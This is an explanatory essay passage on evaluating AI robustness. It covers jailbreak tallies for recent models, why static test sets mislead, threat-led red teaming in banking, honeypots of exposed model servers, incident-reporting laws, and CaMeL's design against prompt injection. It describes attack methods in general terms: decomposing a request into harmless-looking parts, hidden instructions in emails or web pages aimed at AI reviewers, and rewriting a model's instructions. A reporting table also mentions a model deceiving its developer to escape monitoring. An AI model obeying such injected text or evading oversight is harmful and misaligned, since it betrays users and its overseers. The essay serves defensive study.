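Trajectory Labs' September results show how much the number of breaks depends on what counts as one. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work, because the model had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless and fell within Anthropic's rules. Four of these ended in a working attack on a known flaw, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but doesn't report a test of this. Fable 5.1 alone produced no working attack, but a criminal who used both models would still have one.

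SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Without an agreed definition of a jailbreak, each side can count the same conversation as a success.

OpenAI made a more general claim, that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It based this on offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, checks against jailbreaks from earlier testing, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. The checks against earlier jailbreaks are a static test set, so they can show that a repair still works but not that the next attack will fail. The automated red-teaming is better evidence because it can find new attacks.

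OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement on that set. But an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The result supports the claim that Astra is more robust than the last model against these tests, and OpenAI's phrase is reasonable if readers understand it that way.

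### Doesn't every field rely on its tests?

One could object that this standard is unfair, because a state-of-the-art claim in any empirical field is relative to the tests used. Engineers test bridges with particular loads and doctors test drugs on particular patients, and nobody demands proof about every possible load or patient.

Attackers choose their inputs after seeing how the defence behaves. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes two assumptions behind most tests in machine learning, that the inputs a model will receive come from the same source as the test inputs, and that each input is independent of the others. An attacker can break the first by sending something unusual and the second by sending the same successful input repeatedly. Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary photographs wrong. An attacker who finds one of those photographs and submits it 1,000 times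 will get 1,000 errors.

The result also depends on who goes first. Goodfellow notes that when the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. A static test set gives the defender this advantage. In real use, the defender normally goes first, and the attacker can study the defence for as long as necessary. Publishing how a defence works and which attacks it stops also weakens it, because attackers can skip the attacks that would fail.

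The objection is still partly right. Medicine also has opponents that respond, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, yet doctors still compare drugs. Many attackers also adapt very little to defences. If most phishers keep blurring logos for years, the filter that does best against blurred logos will probably remain a good choice for that time. A state-of-the-art claim is most likely to fail against the attackers who have the most to gain from studying the filter.

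Athalye and colleagues suggest wording that avoids much of the trouble. A designer might claim 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to the model and can change each pixel by no more than a stated amount. Other researchers can then try to disprove the claim, and a bank that reads it can see that it doesn't cover a thief who changes the whole picture or phones the call centre.

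## Ways to make up for the missing experience

A bank can learn from a carefully worded claim which attacks nobody tested, but it still has to find out which of those attacks thieves use. Banks have long had the same problem with their ordinary computer systems, and financial regulators have a fairly thorough way to deal with it.

### Tests built on threat intelligence

UK regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm hires two independent companies. A threat-intelligence company works out who is likely to attack the firm, supports each profile with evidence, looks for what an attacker could discover about the firm's most important systems, and writes attack scenarios. A penetration-testing company comments on the drafts so that the scenarios are feasible, then carries them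 out while the intelligence company continues to supply details.

The European Union's version, TIBER-EU, works in much the same way. According to the European Central Bank's handbook, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the intelligence stage takes about four to six weeks and produces a broad set of scenarios, from which the firm picks at least three. These must include at least one that interrupts a service, one that alters data and one that leaks information. The testers attack the systems the firm uses every day, and its blue team doesn't know about the test.

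For example, the intelligence company might learn from two other banks that a gang recruits students to open accounts, makes small payments for a month and then phones to register a trusted payee. The scenario would specify how much the gang wants to steal, how long it will wait and which tools it has. A red team following that scenario would phone the call centre, which researchers working from a public dataset of card transactions could not do. The scenario addresses step 2 of the argument by replacing some of the testers' guesses with evidence about criminals.

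The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore the legal and ethical limits that bind testers. The firm being tested can make up for some of this by giving the testers "leg-ups", meaning access or information, when they need it. For example, a bank could give its red team the login of an analyst whom a gang might have bribed. The exercise would then show what the gang could do after the bribe, but not whether the analyst would have taken it.

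These tests cost a lot, so firms don't run them often. Regulation Tomorrow reports that EU law requires financial entities to carry them out at least every three years. A bank that retrained its fraud model every two months would produce 18 versions between tests.

The evidence that the schemes work comes mostly from the people who run them. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) calls CBEST "highly effective", but a comparison of later losses at tested and untested banks would be more convincing. The CBEST guide finds, more specifically, that simulating malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers is valuable, because firms may have fewer defences inside their networks than at the edge.

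### Google's red team and its analysts

Google does something similar within one company. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) explains that Google's AI red team used the work of the company's threat-intelligence analysts to decide which exercises to run first and to make them resemble real attacks. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) adds that, after choosing an attacker to simulate, the team reads current research to separate practical attacks from theoretical ones and consults the staff who test for abusive content.

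The analysts have less to offer here than they would for ordinary intrusions. Fabian and Rosenblatt cite the "fortunate rarity (so far) of real-world AI attacks" as a reason to do more red-teaming. That is a good reason, but the rarity also means that the red team has to invent more about the attacker than it would if it were imitating a well-known gang of card thieves.

Inventing attacks can sometimes make up for not having seen real ones. The 2023 paper described a hypothetical phisher who hides text in an email telling an AI filter that the email is legitimate. By 2026, Unit 42 had found a scam page designed to fool an AI advertisement reviewer in much the same way. The scammers may have got the idea from researchers, who had been publishing such attacks for years, and one match doesn't show how many of the team's other ideas criminals never tried.

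Google's testers are not allowed to bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they attack made-up accounts instead of customers'. A made-up account has no owner who might be confused, greedy or in a hurry, so the exercises are probably better at finding technical weaknesses than at measuring how many people a fraud would fool.

### Decoys that record attackers

One way to collect intelligence on real attacks is to set up a decoy system, called a honeypot. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts it is worth investigating.

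In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys for 84 days between June and September 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, a program that runs language models on one's own computer and doesn't require a password by default. They sent prepared replies instead of running a model, and two could also do simple sums and repeat a phrase on request.

The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of these were only queries about which software or models the server had. Of roughly 56,000 requests to use a model, more than half contained simple arithmetic, probably to check whether a model was there and how capable it was. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or read files containing passwords. Others tried to rewrite a model's instructions so that it would ask its users for money.

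Only 19 prompts tested whether the model would produce toxic content, such as instructions for making illegal drugs, while visitors made 501 requests to download models altered so they wouldn't refuse. An attacker who can install such a model doesn't need a jailbreak, so a red team that only tried jailbreaks on an exposed server would be testing something these visitors rarely attempted.

The totals need careful reading because one address accounted for 63,690 interactions, more than a fifth of them all, and Elzer and colleagues warn that legitimate research scanners also contact such servers. One visitor tried a series of known flaws and labelled the attempts with catalogue numbers, some of which didn't exist or belonged to something else. Decoys record what visitors do but not why, so this could have been a criminal's new tool or someone's harmless test of one.

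A decoy that can't do much also records only the beginning of an attack. Elzer and colleagues saw no one hide instructions in material for a model to read or use the servers to attack others. But the servers had no model to read such material, and an attacker who wanted to use a server against others would soon have found that it didn't work.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes decoys that imitate 14 kinds of AI service using fixed replies and never run anything a visitor sends. A real model would be more convincing, but Hammouchi and Lenzini deliberately avoided using one because attackers could jailbreak and misuse it. In an early deployment, the decoys caught a program for stealing cloud login details. It arrived from three sources by a method that didn't match any single flaw catalogued at the time. So a decoy can record an attack that its designers didn't expect.

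Hammouchi and Lenzini say that only the small minority of visitors who test for reasoning will notice the fixed replies. Defenders probably know least about these visitors. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an automated attacker recognised open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% without the list. Decoys therefore help with the problem in step 3 by adding to the record of real attacks, but they share that record's bias towards careless attackers.

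### Watching the real system

A company can also monitor its own product after release. The attackers it detects are targeting something the company really owns, though it will miss those who look like ordinary customers. If it has two separate ways of finding attacks, it can estimate how many it misses.

Suppose the bank's analysts find 60 attacks on its fraud model in a year, customers report 50, and 20 attacks are on both lists. The bank then knows of 90 attacks. Customers reported a third of the attacks that the analysts found, so if they reported a third of all attacks, there were about 150 and the bank missed about 60. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if analysts and customers both tend to notice the clumsy attacks, because the lists then overlap more than they would by chance.

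Chatbot developers can collect jailbreaks from their logs and from public forums, and use them to check that an update hasn't brought back old weaknesses. But criminals have good reason to keep a profitable jailbreak off public forums, and the collection becomes a static test set if developers stop adding to it.

### Sharing what happened

A bank that records an attack helps other banks only if it tells them. MITRE runs a scheme in which anyone can submit an AI incident and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. MITRE (2025) made faster sharing one of the programme's aims for that year. Anonymity helps with victims who keep quiet to protect their reputation, but not with attacks that victims never notice. Anonymising a report can also remove the details that make it useful. Other banks can learn from "a bank lost money through payees registered by phone" without knowing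 the bank's name, but "a financial firm's model made errors" is too vague to be much help.

Governments are also encouraging companies to share security information. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the United States would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to exchange information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), a US task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Those reports would cover attacks that use AI, whereas the missing experience is with attacks on machine-learning systems. They would include a gang that used a chatbot to write malware, but not a phisher who blurred a logo by hand to fool a detector.

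### What two state laws require

California and New York require some reporting. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a company that trains a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

New York's RAISE Act gives such companies 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. This deadline comes from an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

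Both laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The table applies the definition to some examples, all involving a frontier model.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt | No |
| Thieves copy the weights and someone is injured as a result | Yes |
| A gang uses a jailbreak to run a $77 million fraud | No |
| A prompt injection makes an assistant leak a company's emails | No |
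| The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and does over $1 billion of damage | Yes |
| The developer loses control of the model and someone dies | Yes |
| The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Yes |

So the definition doesn't cover ordinary attacks on models. The bank's fraud model isn't a frontier model either, so the bank would have nothing to report, however much a thief stole. Probably none of the ten incidents from MITRE's catalogue would have qualified.

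The public won't see the reports, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. The high threshold is sensible for laws about catastrophes, since an office that received a report of every jailbreak would have trouble finding the serious ones. But it also means the reports can't show whether victims of ordinary attacks have been keeping quiet.

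### When sharing helps the attacker

Secrecy is also justified in part because a good description of an attack can teach someone to carry it out. Elzer and colleagues published their decoy's code and a dataset of what visitors sent, with the addresses disguised. Other researchers can now check the results and run more decoys, but attackers can also study the prepared replies and learn to recognise them.

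Ordinary software flaws are usually published after they are repaired, but when nobody can fully repair a weakness in a model, there is no safe date to publish it. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays and coordination among more organisations for such flaws, especially in models whose weights are public. During a delay, however, other companies may release products with the same weakness.

Defenders can often test their systems using only a general description of an attack. A tester who hears that phishers are blurring logos can blur some logos, and sharing this doesn't help phishers, because they already do it. Companies could therefore share attackers' goals and general methods widely, and share the exact text of attacks with only a few trusted people. Secrecy is most valuable when an attack is new, few criminals know about it, and nobody can stop it yet. Once criminals are selling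 an attack to one another, secrecy mostly prevents defenders from learning about it.

### More testers, and permission to test

Bug bounties address the parts of step 2 that arise because testers are too few, too similar and too interested in novelty. They bring in people a company would never have hired, including some who speak other languages or know other trades.

A bounty can't easily match what a criminal could earn. Someone who finds a jailbreak that 500 people would each buy for $100 could make $50,000 by selling it, five times as much as a $10,000 bounty. Many people would give up much more than the extra $40,000 to avoid the risk of prison, so the hunters who accept the bounty are likely to be the more law-abiding ones. A bounty for attacks on the fraud model also won't reveal the problem with the call centre.

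Other potential testers stay away because they might lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. A company can offer them a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. This costs little and removes an obstacle, but its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the tests that people were too afraid to run. The promise also covers only the company's own rights, so a bank, for example, can't use it to permit testers to steal from its customers.

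### Preparing for the last attacker

Defenders who learn from recorded attacks could still be unprepared for new ones. For example, an intelligence report limited to observed attacks would not have warned advertisers' AI reviewers about the scam page before it appeared. Attackers could also read such reports and choose an attack that the reports don't cover.

TIBER-EU makes some allowance for this by letting one of the three selected scenarios be a "scenario-X", which doesn't have to be based on observed attacks and can use methods that the intelligence company expects to see in future. Allowing only one keeps most of the test tied to evidence, but it also means that at least two scenarios involve attackers resembling those already known.

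The objection is weaker than it sounds because attackers repeat themselves, as phishers do when they reuse old tricks. Their goals also tend to last longer than their methods. If the bank closes the telephone route, the gang with the student accounts will still have those accounts and still want to get money out quickly. A scenario that describes the gang's aims and resources should therefore stay useful longer than a list of its past transfers, which is a reason to prefer intelligence-led exercises to static test sets.

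The objection is strongest when attackers' abilities are changing quickly. AI agents can now do work that once required a skilled programmer, so a profile that describes a gang as patient but technically weak could be wrong within a year.

### Limiting what an attack can do

Some defences don't depend on predicting the attacker. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by putting the right controls around them. They add that AI systems, unlike the internet's routing protocol, are still new enough for developers to standardise on safer designs.

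The best-known example for prompt injection is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It is meant to limit the harm even if a hidden instruction fools the model.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Priya the report she asked for in her last email." One model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Priya's last email, gets the name of the report, fetches that file and sends it to Priya. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the name of the report. If someone has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction may mislead the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program contains no step that forwards the inbox.

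The attacker might still get the second model to return the name of the wrong file, such as a list of salaries. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this against a set of rules before every action. If the rules allow only the personnel department to receive salaries, the system won't send Priya the file.

The protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher, a thief or a program wrote it, or whether anyone has seen it before. For actions the rules cover, this avoids the problem in step 1, that an exercise reveals only the attacks its red team tries. It assumes that the software enforcing the rules has no flaws and that the user's request is honest, so CaMeL offers no protection against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

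CaMeL also makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for AI agents, it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It has particular trouble when the user asks the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as "do everything on the list Priya sent me", because the first model can't plan steps that it isn't allowed to read. It also needs nearly three times as much text processing, which makes it slower and more expensive.

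Some attacks remain possible within the rules. A hidden instruction can make the second model summarise an email falsely, and a user who believes the summary may then take the harmful action themselves. Strict rules also make the system ask the user for approval more often, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them.

Someone also has to write the rules that the software enforces. If the bank put its payment system behind a design like this but kept the rule that trusted payees can receive any amount, the software would enforce that rule correctly and still let the £44,000 go out.
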